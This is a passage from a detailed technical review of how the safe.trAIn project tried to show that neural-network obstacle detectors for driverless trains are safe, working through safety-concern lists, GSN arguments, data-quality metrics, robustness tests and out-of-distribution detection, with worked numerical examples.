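The concerns differ in kind. Inaccurate labels are a defect in the data, poor documentation is a defect in the developers' work, and a lack of robustness is a property of the finished network. They also arise at different times, since developers can check labels before training but can observe drift only after the train enters service.

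### Four steps from a concern to evidence

Schnitzer and colleagues apply the method in four steps, which they illustrate with safe.trAIn's track detector.

In the first step, a team of AI developers, railway experts and safety engineers selects the concerns that apply. For instance, problems with synthetic data matter only if the developers use it. The team should also add any new concerns it discovers.

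The second step is to break each concern down into goals for the application. "Lack of robustness" is too general to measure, and it means different things for a train in fog and a vehicle in a factory hall. For the track detector, the researchers replace it with three goals. The detector must cope with the adverse conditions listed in the ODD, a search for unknown weaknesses must find none, and the developers must justify leaving out deliberate attacks, such as patterns designed to confuse the network. The developers argue that the risk analysis found such attacks extremely unlikely and that training against them has doubtful benefit. Their argument is plausible for a railway line, where a saboteur has simpler means, but it would need to be reviewed if the threat changed.

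In the third step, the team derives verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or fails. Many set a threshold on a measurement, while others depend on judgement, for example by requiring at least *n* independent experts to approve the reasons for the network's design.

The fourth step is to apply the measurements and countermeasures at the right stages of development and operation. If a component fails a requirement, the developers improve it and measure again until it passes. If they keep using the same test data, an inadequate network may eventually pass by luck. For example, if each inadequate version has a 10 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 65 per cent. Developers can guard against this by keeping some test data back for a final check.

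The team can record the result as a table or in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each row of the table links a concern to a component, a lifecycle stage, a requirement and a measure, so an engineer can filter the table for everything due during data collection. A GSN diagram is better for showing why the evidence should support the main claim.

### Inaccurate labels as a worked example

The track detector learns from images in which people or software have marked the track. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the sleepers and gravel as well, the network learns from contradictory examples. Schnitzer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which networks often tolerate well, from systematic errors, which are more likely to make a network learn a wrong pattern.

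A GSN diagram shows claims as rectangles, the reasoning that divides them as parallelograms and evidence as circles. Written as an outline, the argument about labels looks like this:

- Goal 1: Inaccurate labels do not cause unacceptable errors in the track detector.
  - Strategy: Argue from the labelling process, from the measured effect of errors and from automatic checks.
    - Goal 1.1: A labelling process ensures accurate labels.
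      - Requirement 1.1.1: The process follows established quality guidelines. Evidence: the guidelines and a description of the process.
      - Requirement 1.1.2: The annotators know the guidelines. Evidence: the results of a knowledge test.
    - Goal 1.2: Developers have checked the accuracy of the labels and its effect on performance.
      - Requirement 1.2.1: A human inspector has reviewed more than *x* per cent of the labels. Evidence: an inspection report.
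      - Requirement 1.2.2: Label errors change the network's performance by no more than *ε*. Evidence: a sensitivity analysis.
    - Goal 1.3: Software detects inaccurate labels and the developers resolve them.
      - Requirement 1.3: The developers have corrected or removed every image whose estimated label accuracy is below a threshold *v*. Evidence: the results of the automatic check and a record of the corrections.

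For requirement 1.2.2, the developers train the same type of network twice, once with accurate labels and once with labels that they have deliberately made worse. They test both versions on separate images with accurate labels and compare the results:

*|PI(F_acc) − PI(F_inacc)| ≤ ε*

*F_acc* and *F_inacc* are the two networks, and *PI* is a performance indicator. For the track detector, the researchers suggest intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If the networks score 0.90 and 0.87, the difference of 0.03 meets the requirement with a threshold of 0.05 but not with one of 0.02.

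The experiment shows only the effect of errors that the developers chose to insert. Suppose the annotators never mark the track beyond 400 m because they can't see it clearly. If the developers test the effect of slightly blurred edges instead, they will probably find little difference and meet the requirement. If the test labels also stop at 400 m, a network that misses the distant track even gets a perfect score. The developers would find this error only if a guideline covered distant track and an inspector checked for it.

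The choice of *x* also needs to be justified. If ten out of 10,000 images contain a particular labelling error, an inspector who reviews a random 20 per cent has about an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one. That may be enough to discover the error, but the developers would still have to find the other mislabelled images. Schnitzer and colleagues leave *x*, *ε* and *v* open because they depend on the application.

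Meller and colleagues report that Siemens Mobility and Siemens AG developed a detailed labelling process with manual inspections and automatic checks, and that Siemens Mobility also uses it outside the project. This is useful evidence for goal 1.1, but they give no figures for label accuracy, which goal 1.2 would need.

### Which concerns the project could answer

Zeller and Schnitzer go through all 22 concerns and explain how a developer can deal with each. Their answers fall into four groups:

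| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements and tests can show mitigation | Hardware (5), bias (8), labels (9), representation (10), data splitting (11), over- and underfitting (14), explainability (15), robustness (17), operational data (20) |
| Documents, reviews and established processes can show mitigation | ODD (1), performance requirements (2), documentation (3), transparency (4), data source (6), data understanding (7), model design (13), integration (19) |
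| Mitigation not demonstrated | Synthetic data (12), corner cases (16), uncertainty (18), data drift (21) |
| Set aside as irrelevant | Concept drift (22) |

The measurements include robustness tests, training curves and analyses of the data. Developers can also check that the network runs fast enough on the computer intended for the train. They can collect operational data on a test track or in "shadow mode", in which the software runs on an ordinary train without controlling it.

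Documents and reviews give weaker assurance. A review of the network's design shows that qualified people considered it, but they may all have made the same mistake. EN 50128 also relies heavily on reviews, so railway assessors know this kind of evidence well, but they have much less experience judging which design choices in a neural network lead to dangerous errors.

Zeller and Schnitzer mostly describe methods that *can* demonstrate mitigation of the 17 concerns in the first two groups, so the count doesn't mean that the project's detector passed 17 tests. In the Fraunhofer report, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues write that the partners could judge the contribution of the metrics only qualitatively because nobody had defined thresholds for them. The partners assessed whether the evidence already proved a safety goal or whether a metric could plausibly address it. A quantitative judgement would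 require thresholds derived for a real system.

Meller and colleagues mention that nLoop, a software tool from Edge Case Research, let developers enter thresholds and generate validation reports automatically. The two accounts are compatible, because the tool can store a threshold and compare results with it without justifying the value.

The partners also applied the method in depth to only part of the system. Fraunhofer developed GSN safety cases for the track detector and the mid-level fusion, focusing on robustness, performance, data quality and explainability. The automatic validation reports covered the same two components. A complete safety case would also need similar arguments for the detectors that find people and large obstacles.

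### The four concerns without a demonstrated answer

Zeller and Schnitzer introduce the four unanswered concerns by saying that no sufficient method or metric is available for them. In their explanations, they give different reasons.

The project had a theoretical argument for synthetic data but couldn't demonstrate it. Schnitzer and colleagues propose showing that the network performs about equally well on real and synthetic images and that its neurons respond similarly to both. They add the second condition because the first depends heavily on which images the developers compare. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of a gap between real and synthetic data. This directly weakens the testing pillar, because real recordings of dangerous encounters are scarce and the project relied partly on simulated ones.

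To handle corner cases, developers need a way to find unusual situations within an ODD so that they can test the network on them, and the train needs a reliable way to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. The project lacked both. It did have a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, and Zeller shows it correctly picking out a shopping trolley and a signal box. These examples show that the idea can work, but they don't establish how often the monitor would miss such an input.

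Data drift occurs when the inputs change after training, for example because vegetation grows or a new type of camera replaces the old one. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, methods for detecting such changes exist, but the project didn't apply them to its detector. Detecting a drop in performance is harder than detecting a change in the images, because dangerous obstacles are so rare that a train in service provides almost no direct evidence that the detector's recall has fallen. Data drift may therefore not be the easiest of the four concerns to resolve, even though methods for detecting it exist.

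Uncertainty is the most puzzling case. Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not address it, although their own abstract lists uncertainty among the aspects the project considered. Meller and colleagues name determining and evaluating uncertainty as one of three principles of the safety architecture. The project partially implemented this principle, for example in the high-level fusion.

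The statements are consistent if they refer to different tasks. The architecture uses uncertainty values, whereas addressing the concern requires evidence that these values are correct. Suppose a detector reports 90 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 answers. About 900 should then be right. If only 700 are, the fused result may be far too confident even if the fusion combines the values perfectly. Zeller and Schnitzer require developers to show that they have sufficiently reduced several kinds of uncertainty, including those from noisy inputs and gaps in what the network has learned, and that a reliable monitor works during operation. On this reading, the project designed a way to process uncertainty but did not validate it. "Not addressed" is still too strong for the project as a whole.

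### Why the project set concept drift aside

Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a familiar input, unlike data drift, where the train encounters new kinds of scenes. Zeller and Schnitzer consider concept drift irrelevant because they assume that obstacles won't change significantly. Their example is that humans won't evolve during the lifetime of a train.

The example is true but covers only one of the two use cases. Zeller's list of heavy obstacles is explicitly open-ended and includes cars and lorries, whose appearance can change greatly over a train's decades in service. People also wear new kinds of clothing and ride new kinds of scooters. Most of these changes are data drift in the strict sense, because a person on an unfamiliar scooter is a new input but the correct label is still "person". The strict definition therefore supports the decision better than the stated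 reason does. But it reclassifies the problem as data drift, which the project hadn't resolved either.

Real concept drift could still happen if the operator changed the rules, for example by requiring trains to brake for sheep, which they were previously allowed to ignore. The images of sheep would be the same, but the correct reaction would be different. Because the operator makes such a change deliberately, the developers can respond with new labels, training and tests. A safety case could therefore exclude *unnoticed* concept drift, provided it requires the operator to report every change to the list of relevant objects.

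### From mitigated concerns to a safe system

Zeller and Schnitzer write that, to demonstrate that the obstacle detector is safe, they need to show that all the concerns are sufficiently mitigated. Four remain open, so the demonstration is incomplete by that standard. Even if the project had resolved all 22, it would need further premises to conclude that the train is safe.

One assumption behind the argument is that the list is complete. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists are not presented as complete, and recommend adding concerns that come up in a particular application. They compare the list with established ways of identifying hazards, which also begin with known problems. This is a fair defence, because no safety method can guarantee that engineers have thought of everything. Still, the list describes weaknesses of AI components and has no separate entry for two detectors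 missing the same person. The developers have to address that in the redundancy pillar, where the project didn't count joint misses.

The conclusion also depends on the thresholds. Zeller and Schnitzer explain that the effect of a concern on the safety of the whole system may be impossible to determine clearly, so experts have to judge which values are good enough. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for every metric could create false confidence, and want a mixed team to discuss the evidence and document why it is adequate. This makes the judgement easier to examine, but "verifiable" still overstates what the method can do. An assessor can verify that a score of 0.91 exceeds a threshold of 0.90, but whether 0.90 is safe remains a matter of opinion unless somebody connects it to missed obstacles.

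The choice of metric can weaken this connection further. On straight, level track, the image area of the track beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the nearest visible track is 20 m from the camera, everything beyond 200 m accounts for (20/200)² = 1 per cent of the track pixels. A network that missed all of this distant track and marked the rest perfectly would have an IoU of 0.99. But 200 m is less than half the stopping distance from 100 km/h, so the system has to locate the track much further ahead. Developers could expose this failure by calculating the IoU separately for each range of distances.

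Concerns can also depend on one another. Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness partly by altering real images, such as by changing their brightness to imitate different light. They note that this evidence is valid only if the altered images are realistic enough and the ODD is adequate. Zeller and Schnitzer count robustness, but not the realism of synthetic data, among the answerable concerns, so the answer on robustness relies on a question that is still open. A remedy for one concern can also aggravate another. For example, developers who add simulated images of crouching people to fill a gap in the data become more dependent on the simulation.

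Small remaining errors can add up. Suppose eight concerns each cause the system to miss another 0.2 per cent of obstacles. An expert might accept each one as negligible, but together they would cause it to miss 1.6 per cent, which exceeds the project's target of 1 per cent. Ticking off each concern separately would not reveal this, so the developers need to measure or estimate the combined effect.

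Schnitzer and colleagues accept much of this criticism in advance. They state that their method does not estimate the probability of harm or guarantee safety in general, and they regard it as one part of a larger safety case. They also warn that information can get lost when a team divides a broad concern into measurable goals, a risk they consider typical of top-down safety arguments. Their modest claim is convincing. The method makes developers less likely to forget a known problem and gives assessors a clear record of what the developers did about it.

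Weiß and colleagues report that there is no established procedure for deciding whether a set of metrics is sufficient. The partners discussed checking the metrics against the GSN safety case, but this works only if the safety case is already complete and good enough. They also considered using standards to decide, but the standards proved too abstract.

### The alternative of arguing from lifecycle stages

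AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, builds the argument differently. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, it starts from the system's safety goals and uses GSN patterns to derive the evidence that developers must produce at each stage of the AI lifecycle. It makes no assumptions about AI's particular strengths and weaknesses.

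In the label example, a developer following AMLAS would start with what the train must achieve and work out what the training data must be like, including how accurate the labels must be. A developer using the Landscape would start with inaccurate labels as a known danger and look for ways to control it. The Landscape gives more help to a team that doesn't know what typically goes wrong, while AMLAS provides a clearer route from the safety target to each piece of evidence.

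Zeller and Schnitzer criticise an application of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that detects pedestrians. They note that the argument became huge even for a very restricted ODD, and that it was unclear whether it was complete and detailed enough. Both objections apply to their own method. Schnitzer and colleagues need ten verifiable requirements to cover three concerns for the track detector. At that rate, 22 concerns would lead to more than 70 requirements for a single component, and the system has several learned components. The table format makes this many requirements easier to manage, but somebody still has to justify every threshold.

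The two methods are compatible, and safe.trAIn used both to some extent. Its safe MLOps process bases its data and machine-learning lifecycle partly on AMLAS and assigns the concerns to its phases. Developers could go further and derive the thresholds from the 1 per cent target. For instance, if they allowed track-position errors to cause 0.2 percentage points of the misses, the track detector would have to place the track accurately enough, at the full stopping distance, in 99.8 per cent of encounters. An assessor could then see why this threshold matters. To support it with 95 per cent confidence, the developers would need about 1,500 independent and representative test encounters without such an error.

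## Measures of the training data and the neural networks

Checking many of the verifiable requirements in the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns requires a measurement. Meller and colleagues report that the partners identified and implemented 20 metrics for this purpose. Some measure the data before training, and others are used to find weaknesses in the trained network.

### Twenty metrics in four groups

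| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Performance | Intersection over union for each class; cycle time of the fusion; number of objects the fusion detects; a library of fusion metrics; metrics for out-of-distribution detection; prototype-based out-of-distribution detection; QI² network analysis |
| Robustness | Semantic Performance Discrepancy; robustness quantification; robustness certification; data-driven verification |
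| Explainability and transparency | Equivalent Class Sets (ECS); saliency map metric; visual inspection coverage; visual exploration of image content; ODD concept coverage; bias and fairness; QI² network analysis |
| Data quality | QI² data quality; Regional Max SHLQI²; K-Projection Coverage |

The table has 21 entries because it lists QI² network analysis in two groups. ECS is grouped under explainability although it mainly examines data, and some of the "metrics" produce a list or a picture instead of a number. The partners wrote a fact sheet for each metric, covering what it does, its limits and the concerns it addresses.

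Twenty metrics are not twenty independent pieces of evidence if some of them work on similar principles. Weiß and colleagues at Fraunhofer checked the early collection for gaps and overlaps, and counted each group of similar metrics only once. They found it hard to judge how strongly many of the metrics overlap.

The reported results also come from very different datasets, including RailSem19, a public collection of railway scenes, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

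| Method | Main concern | Data behind the reported results |
|---|---|---|
| ECS and QI² | Wrong labels, gaps in the data | Artificial points and MNIST |
| Semantic Performance Discrepancy | Groups that the network detects badly | RailSem19, and photographs of faces |
| Visual inspection with ScrutinAI | Lack of explainability | RailSem19 |
| Robustness checks | Lack of robustness | Artificially altered images, without scores |
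| Saliency map scoring | Lack of explainability | Example images, without scores |
| Prototype-based out-of-distribution detection | Unusual objects, data drift | Road benchmarks, and railway images without scores |

### Equivalent Class Sets

Similar inputs, such as images, should usually have similar outputs, such as the label "person". ECS and QI² both search for cases where they don't. Hochschule Düsseldorf and Siemens Mobility developed the two methods from QUEEN, a procedure for building neural networks. Waschulzik, who co-wrote Siemens Mobility's final report, described QUEEN in a 1999 doctoral thesis.

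To use ECS, developers choose one way of measuring the distance between two inputs and another for two outputs. They also set thresholds, *δ_in* and *δ_out*, up to which a distance counts as small. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2023), in *ECS*, then sort every pair of examples into one of four sets, using E for a small distance and U for a large one:

| Set | Input distance | Output distance | What such a pair may mean |
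|---|---|---|---|
| EE | *d_in ≤ δ_in* | *d_out ≤ δ_out* | A common case with its usual answer |
| EU | *d_in ≤ δ_in* | *d_out > δ_out* | A wrong label, a rare case or a border between classes |
| UE | *d_in > δ_in* | *d_out ≤ δ_out* | Different-looking examples of one class |
| UU | *d_in > δ_in* | *d_out > δ_out* | Two unrelated examples |

An invented data set of five shapes shows how this works. The only input is the height of each shape divided by its width.

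| Shape | Height ÷ width | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Bush |
| B | 1.2 | Bush |
| C | 3.0 | Person |
| D | 3.2 | Person |
| E | 3.1 | Bush |

With *δ_in* = 0.5 and *δ_out* = 0, the ten pairs divide as follows:

- **EE:** A–B, C–D
- **EU:** C–E, D–E
- **UE:** A–E, B–E
- **UU:** A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D

Shape E belongs to both EU pairs, and both of its near neighbours have a different label. C and D each have one near neighbour with the same label, so a developer would look at E first. E may be a mislabelled person or a tall, narrow bush, and ECS can't be used to distinguish the two.

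In a larger data set, the software pairs each example with its nearest neighbours and counts how many pairs fall into each set. Sieberichs and colleagues tried this on 1,000 artificial points in four partly overlapping clusters. They treated a point as an outlier if more than 70 of its 100 nearest neighbours formed EU pairs with it. A point that forms many UE and UU pairs with its nearest neighbours is isolated and may represent a kind of input that the data set barely covers.

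### QI²

ECS depends heavily on where developers draw the line between near and far. QI², the "integrated quality indicator", needs no such line because it compares the distances themselves. Geerkens, Sieberichs and colleagues (2023), in *QI²*, divide every distance by the average distance in the data set, which puts inputs and outputs on a common scale. They then calculate

*QI²R = (1 / |P²|) · Σ (D_in − D_out)²*

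where *D_in* and *D_out* are the scaled distances of a pair. *|P²|* is the number of pairs, counted in both directions and including each point paired with itself, so five points give 25. The result is 0 if output distances are exactly proportional to input distances, and it grows as the two diverge.

For the five shapes, the average input distance is 1.008. If the output distance is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, its average is 0.48. The suspicious pair C–E has a scaled input distance of 0.1 / 1.008 ≈ 0.10 and a scaled output distance of 1 / 0.48 ≈ 2.08, so it contributes about 3.94 to the sum each time it is counted. QI²R over all pairs is 1.28, and changing E's label to "person" reduces it to 0.02. For comparison, random, normally distributed data with one input and one output have a value of 1.

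A single value for the whole data set doesn't show where the problem is. Geerkens and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for each example and its nearest neighbours, starting with a few neighbours and adding more. They collect the results in a histogram called SHLQI².

In a classification task, QI²R jumps when the first differently labelled example enters an otherwise uniform neighbourhood. If 99 of 100 examples share a label, the average output distance is only about 0.02, and dividing by it raises QI²R to about 50. A second differently labelled example roughly doubles the average, so QI²R drops to about 25. Developers can look for outliers by searching for a steep rise within an example's first 5 to 25 neighbours.

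Siemens Mobility's Regional Max SHLQI² condenses the histogram into a curve so developers can compare two data sets, for example real and simulated images. This could help with the unresolved concern about synthetic data. But the curve describes how complicated the relation between inputs and outputs is, so two data sets could have matching curves even if their images look quite different.

### From handwritten digits to railway images

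Both papers test their method on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, each showing one digit in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. Sieberichs and colleagues examined each image's 200 nearest neighbours and classed the image as an outlier if more than 180 of them were close but showed a different digit. If the labels were random, about 180 of the 200 would show a different digit, because there are ten digits. This criterion yielded 804 outliers, or 1.3 per cent of the images, and the nine printed in the paper all look odd.

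They suggest that developers could remove such images to improve the data. This would be risky on a railway, because the odd-looking images may be the only ones of a worker carrying a large panel or crouching beside a mast. Removing them from the training data would leave the network with even fewer examples of these cases to learn from, and if they were also removed from the test data, the tests would not reveal the weakness. Geerkens and colleagues propose the safer rule that a person checks the label of every potential outlier.

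Both papers also count how many images lie in uniform groups, where an image's nearest neighbours show the same digit:

| Size of group | Images in such groups, ECS | Images in such groups, QI² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38,383 | 25,405 |
| 200 | 27,351 | 16,769 |
| 500 | 14,745 | 8,230 |
| 1,000 | 7,851 | 2,919 |

One reason for the difference is that ECS allowed up to five exceptions per group. The choice of measure can decide whether a dataset meets a verifiable requirement. If a safety case required at least half of the images to lie in uniform groups of 100, MNIST would pass with ECS (64 per cent) but fail with QI² (42 per cent).

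Railway images are much harder to compare than the digit images used here. Sieberichs and colleagues acknowledge that pixel-wise distance usually works badly on images, and that it works here because the digits are centred and grey. If a person in a railway image appears a few pixels further left, most of the pixels around them change, although the meaning of the scene does not. A railway image also contains many objects, so developers need a sensible distance between whole sets of labels. Both methods depend on the quality of these distances, which weakens the papers' claim that users need no prior knowledge of the data.

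The team in Düsseldorf had little opportunity to test this on the railway. Geerkens and Sieberichs report that labelled driving data arrived late and in limited amounts, which hampered their checks of data quality. They applied the two methods to data for the RBF person classifier, but report no scores. They also developed a method that finds faulty labels in object detection data by comparing image features, without any training. It was still under review when they wrote their final report.

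Better distance measures would not help QI² detect a systematic error. If every annotator stops marking the track at 400 m, similar images all have the same incomplete label, so their pairs fall into the EE set and QI² stays low.

Neither method can compare the data with the ODD. K-Projection Coverage does so in part. Metrics of this kind generally count how many combinations of any *k* conditions occur in the data. An ODD with ten attributes and four values each has only 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values from different attributes, which developers can realistically cover. Data that covers every pair may still contain no person crouching on a curve in the rain, because that combines three conditions.

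### Finding groups that the detector misses

Semantic Performance Discrepancy searches for groups of people whom a network overlooks much more often than average. Weiß and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Software cuts each labelled person out of the test images.
2. CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts, compares each cut-out with descriptions such as "a person wearing a red jacket". From this, it assigns attributes listed in the ODD, including age, gender, clothing and behaviour.
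3. The software adds how well the detector under test found each person.
4. SliceLine, a search algorithm, lists the groups, or "slices", on which the detector does much worse than average.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains the SliceLine search. Each person gets an error of 0 if the detector found them and 1 if it missed them, so a group's average error is its miss rate. SliceLine starts with single attributes and discards groups below a minimum size. It then tries combinations of up to four attributes, a limit Fraunhofer set so that mistakes in the attributes would not add up.

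Combinations of attributes matter because a weakness may hardly be visible in single attributes. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of 1,000 people. It misses 20 per cent of those who are crouching (12 of 60) and 20 per cent of those who appear at dusk (20 of 100), but 9 of the 10 who are crouching at dusk. With a minimum group size of 20, SliceLine would not report this group. With a lower minimum it would, but it would also report many groups that look weak by chance.

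Fraunhofer applied the method to safe.trAIn's person detector, PanopticFCN, on RailSem19, identified the five weakest groups, and recorded each group's size, miss rate and average loss of performance. A safety engineer can act on these results because the groups correspond to conditions in the ODD. In a comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, some competing methods found groups with a larger loss of performance, but Fraunhofer's method described its groups more clearly.

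The weak point is CLIP, which assigned attributes well on artificial images but much less well on RailSem19 and street scenes. Age and gender worked fairly well, but posture, accessories and clothing details caused difficulty. A search for crouching people depends on posture. If the detector misses 60 per cent of crouching people and 10 per cent of others, but only half of the people CLIP marks as crouching really are, the group's measured miss rate is 35 per cent, which greatly understates the weakness.

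Fraunhofer reduced such errors by using several descriptions for each attribute and discarding uncertain answers, but this left more people without an attribute. Human reviewers also checked samples of CLIP's answers. None of this helps with a group that is missing from the test images, and finding no weak groups would not prove that there are none.

### Inspection by a person with ScrutinAI

ScrutinAI is a program that lets a person do this search by hand. The analyst selects part of a test set, such as children or people above a certain size, sees how the network performed on it and opens individual images. The related metric, visual inspection coverage, turns the work into a number:

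*coverage = hours spent / hours required*

This applies only if the analyst finds no unacceptable weakness. If there is one, the value is 0.

Fraunhofer inspected a development version of PanopticFCN on the RailSem19 images that contain people. The network detected 849 of 4,995 people, or 17 per cent. It also made 69 false detections, so about 92 per cent of its detections were correct. The value of the metric was 0.

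A recall of 17 per cent is not comparable with the project's target of 99 per cent, because it counts people in single images, whereas the target concerns whole encounters with dangerous obstacles. Many of the people were also tiny or far from the track. Size alone does not explain some of the failures found in the inspection. The network detected some people but missed others standing next to them, missed several in crowded streets, and missed everyone in certain scenes. It also detected parts of the railway's equipment as people. Some apparent false alarms had a harmless cause, as the network's boxes differed in style from those in the labels.

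The analysts assumed that the network should not miss anyone 36 pixels high, but that missing people below 30 pixels could be acceptable for safety. Whether such misses are acceptable depends on the camera. With 4,000 pixels across a 30-degree view, a person 1.7 m tall is about 22 pixels high at 600 m and reaches 30 pixels only at about 430 m. A train needs 460 m to stop from 100 km/h, so with this camera the 30-pixel limit would allow the network to miss people at the distance where the train has to start braking.

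Weiß and colleagues also suggest that the ODD could exclude inner-city areas, where the network performed poorly. This would be a legitimate use of the ODD, but it would be expensive for regional operators. Their trains usually have to serve towns, where they would then need a driver or a protected track.

ScrutinAI worked as a tool for finding faults, but the metric is less convincing. It gives 0 to a network whether the network has one unacceptable weakness or dozens, so developers cannot use it to track improvement. A high value is also ambiguous, because an inattentive analyst who notices nothing in the required hours produces a perfect score.

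The project could not repeat the inspection on recordings from its own test site in Berlin because their labels were not yet available and only two people appear in them. However good the recordings are, two people are too few to show much about how a detector copes with differences in age, clothing or posture.

### Robustness checks

A network is robust if changes that should not matter leave its answer intact. To test this, the partners generated altered images. Meller and colleagues mention changes to a whole image, such as different weather, brightness or noise, and changes to individual objects. Testers run the network on the original and altered images and compare its performance:

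*loss = performance on original images − performance on altered images*

If recall falls from 95 to 80 per cent when the testers add artificial rain, the loss is 15 percentage points. A small loss is not sufficient evidence of a good network, because one whose recall falls from 50 to 49 per cent is very robust by this measure but misses too many obstacles to be useful. Meller and colleagues describe the approach but give no scores, so it is unclear how robust the project's detectors were.

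Robustness certification aims at proof instead of samples. In its usual form, a certificate for an image *x* states that

*f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε*

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to an image *x* up to the size *ε* can alter the network's answer *f(x)*. No test series could cover every such change. But each certificate applies to only one image, and *ε* is usually tiny compared with the changes caused by rain or dirt. The certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that overlooks a worker in the original image and in all its variants would still receive one.

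Altered images must also resemble what a camera on a train records. Geerkens and Sieberichs cite studies in which lens errors and blur from windscreens considerably impaired image recognition. Their team therefore modelled camera optics on physical principles to study how such errors affect images, sensor fusion and networks. This is more realistic than blurring the whole image equally, because a real lens often blurs the edges more than the centre.

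### Scoring saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. It could show, for example, that a track detector relies on the gravel around the rails. Meller and colleagues turn the map into a score by keeping the parts whose influence is above a threshold and calculating their IoU with the labelled object (the shared area divided by the combined area).

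Suppose a labelled person covers 200 pixels, and 150 pixels exceed the threshold, 100 of them on the person. The combined area is 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 pixels, so the IoU is 100 / 250 = 0.4. With a lower threshold, 400 pixels might count as influential, including all 200 on the person. The IoU would then rise to 200 / 400 = 0.5, although the network and the image are unchanged and the map covers 200 background pixels instead of 50.

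A low score also does not prove that the network is wrong. The network may recognise people by their heads and shoulders, which is sensible but covers only a small part of the body. A high score proves little about other images, because each map explains only one answer. The method is also harder to apply in the most dangerous case, when the network overlooks a person. There is then no detection to explain, so developers have to examine why the network's score for "person" stayed low.

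The project's assessors objected that reading saliency maps depends on subjective interpretation. Scoring the maps by IoU partly addresses this objection, since two people who use the same threshold get the same number. But someone still has to choose the threshold and decide how much overlap is enough. Saliency maps are therefore more useful for finding a suspicious strategy in a network than for proving that its strategy is sound.

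Fraunhofer's search for further explanation methods found no easy way out. Weiß and colleagues compared four:

- **Grad-CAM** and **CLRP** also produce maps for one image at a time.
- **SHAP** estimates how much each part of the input contributed, but it takes a lot of computing and relies on an approximate model that is itself hard to explain.
- **Soft decision trees** can replace a network with readable rules, but perform clearly worse. If they only extract rules from the network, they cope badly with complex ones.

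The partners rated the four in an anonymous survey, and Fraunhofer passed the result on to the developers of the metrics.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A detector trained on people, vehicles and trees may give a confident but meaningless output when something else appears. Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg worked on recognising such out-of-distribution inputs. Its final report describes a detector that combines a neural network with human-readable rules. During operation, a logic component checks whether an input fits what the developers know about the training data. One rule might be that a signal post is taller than it is wide. An assessor can read and challenge such a rule, which is a clear advantage over a saliency map. However, somebody has to write rules that hold for all normal inputs.

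The university also trained networks with artificial outliers designed to be difficult. It reports that this made the networks better at recognizing unknown inputs and more resistant to deliberate interference, but the report contains no figures for the railway.

Fraunhofer's method, PROWL, needs no training on the new task. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that describes each part of an image by a list of numbers, called a feature vector. For each class of object in the ODD, developers supply 5 to 10 example images, from which the software forms one typical vector, the prototype. On the train, it compares each pixel's vector *f* with all prototypes *m*:

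*similarity = max over all classes of (f · m) / (‖f‖ ‖m‖)*

The software assigns the pixel to the class with the most similar prototype. If that similarity is below a threshold, it marks the pixel as unknown. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a pixel whose highest similarity is 0.8, for "rail", is classified as rail, while one whose highest similarity is 0.3 is marked as unknown. A second program, such as CutLER, divides the image into objects so that PROWL can classify whole objects instead of scattered pixels.

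*Finding Dino* (2024) gives results for three datasets of road scenes. Each cell of the table presumably shows average precision (higher is better) followed by the false-alarm rate (lower is better), since these are the usual scores in this field.

| Road data set | PROWL alone | With masks from STEGO | With masks from CutLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 46.0 / 26.6 | 54.0 / 13.5 | 75.3 / 1.8 |
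| FS Static | 61.1 / 20.3 | 45.6 / 26.3 | 70.3 / 8.2 |
| RoadObstacle | 11.1 / 47.0 | 40.2 / 14.1 | 73.5 / 5.6 |

With CutLER, PROWL did better on RoadObstacle than supervised methods trained without additional data, which is impressive for a method that needs only a few examples per class. The table also shows that PROWL depends heavily on how well the image is divided. STEGO made the results on FS Static worse, and without any masks PROWL performed poorly on RoadObstacle. If the masks fail to separate an obstacle from the background, PROWL may miss it.

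Railways have no comparable benchmark, so Fraunhofer took prototypes from RailSem19 and inserted foreign objects into railway scenes. In one image, PROWL marked a dinosaur and two cars as unknown, which was correct because the example had no prototype for cars. In scenes from the Berlin test site, it marked a person, a car and a shopping trolley. Weiß and colleagues call this reliable, but present the railway results only as example images.

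PROWL also marked a small signal between the tracks, again correctly, since the ODD contained no such class. A train that brakes for every unknown object would have stopped for it. Developers can add a prototype for signals, but each new prototype increases the chance that a dangerous object resembles a known one, as a grey boulder might resemble gravel. Weiß and colleagues also note that the dummy objects at the test site often didn't match prototypes made from real images. PROWL may therefore have found some of them more easily than it would find real obstacles.

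Fraunhofer lists detecting data drift as a second use, because a growing number of unknown pixels could indicate that the surroundings are changing. The examples do not test this use or establish how often PROWL misses unknown objects. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, testers would need about 300 independent and representative unknown objects on real track, and PROWL would have to detect all of them.

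## Testing the whole system and renewing the evidence after each change

The 1 per cent limit applies to the whole detector as a train approaches an obstacle, while measures of data and networks cover only single parts of it. Testers can check whether the detector meets the limit only by running all the parts together in many such approaches and counting the missed obstacles. The safe.trAIn partners built a virtual test field for this, where software feeds recorded or simulated sensor data to the detector. They also developed a process for repeating the tests and updating the safety case whenever someone changes a network.

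### How a test run works

Meller and colleagues report that the partners realised only during the project that they needed a written test strategy. It has three levels:

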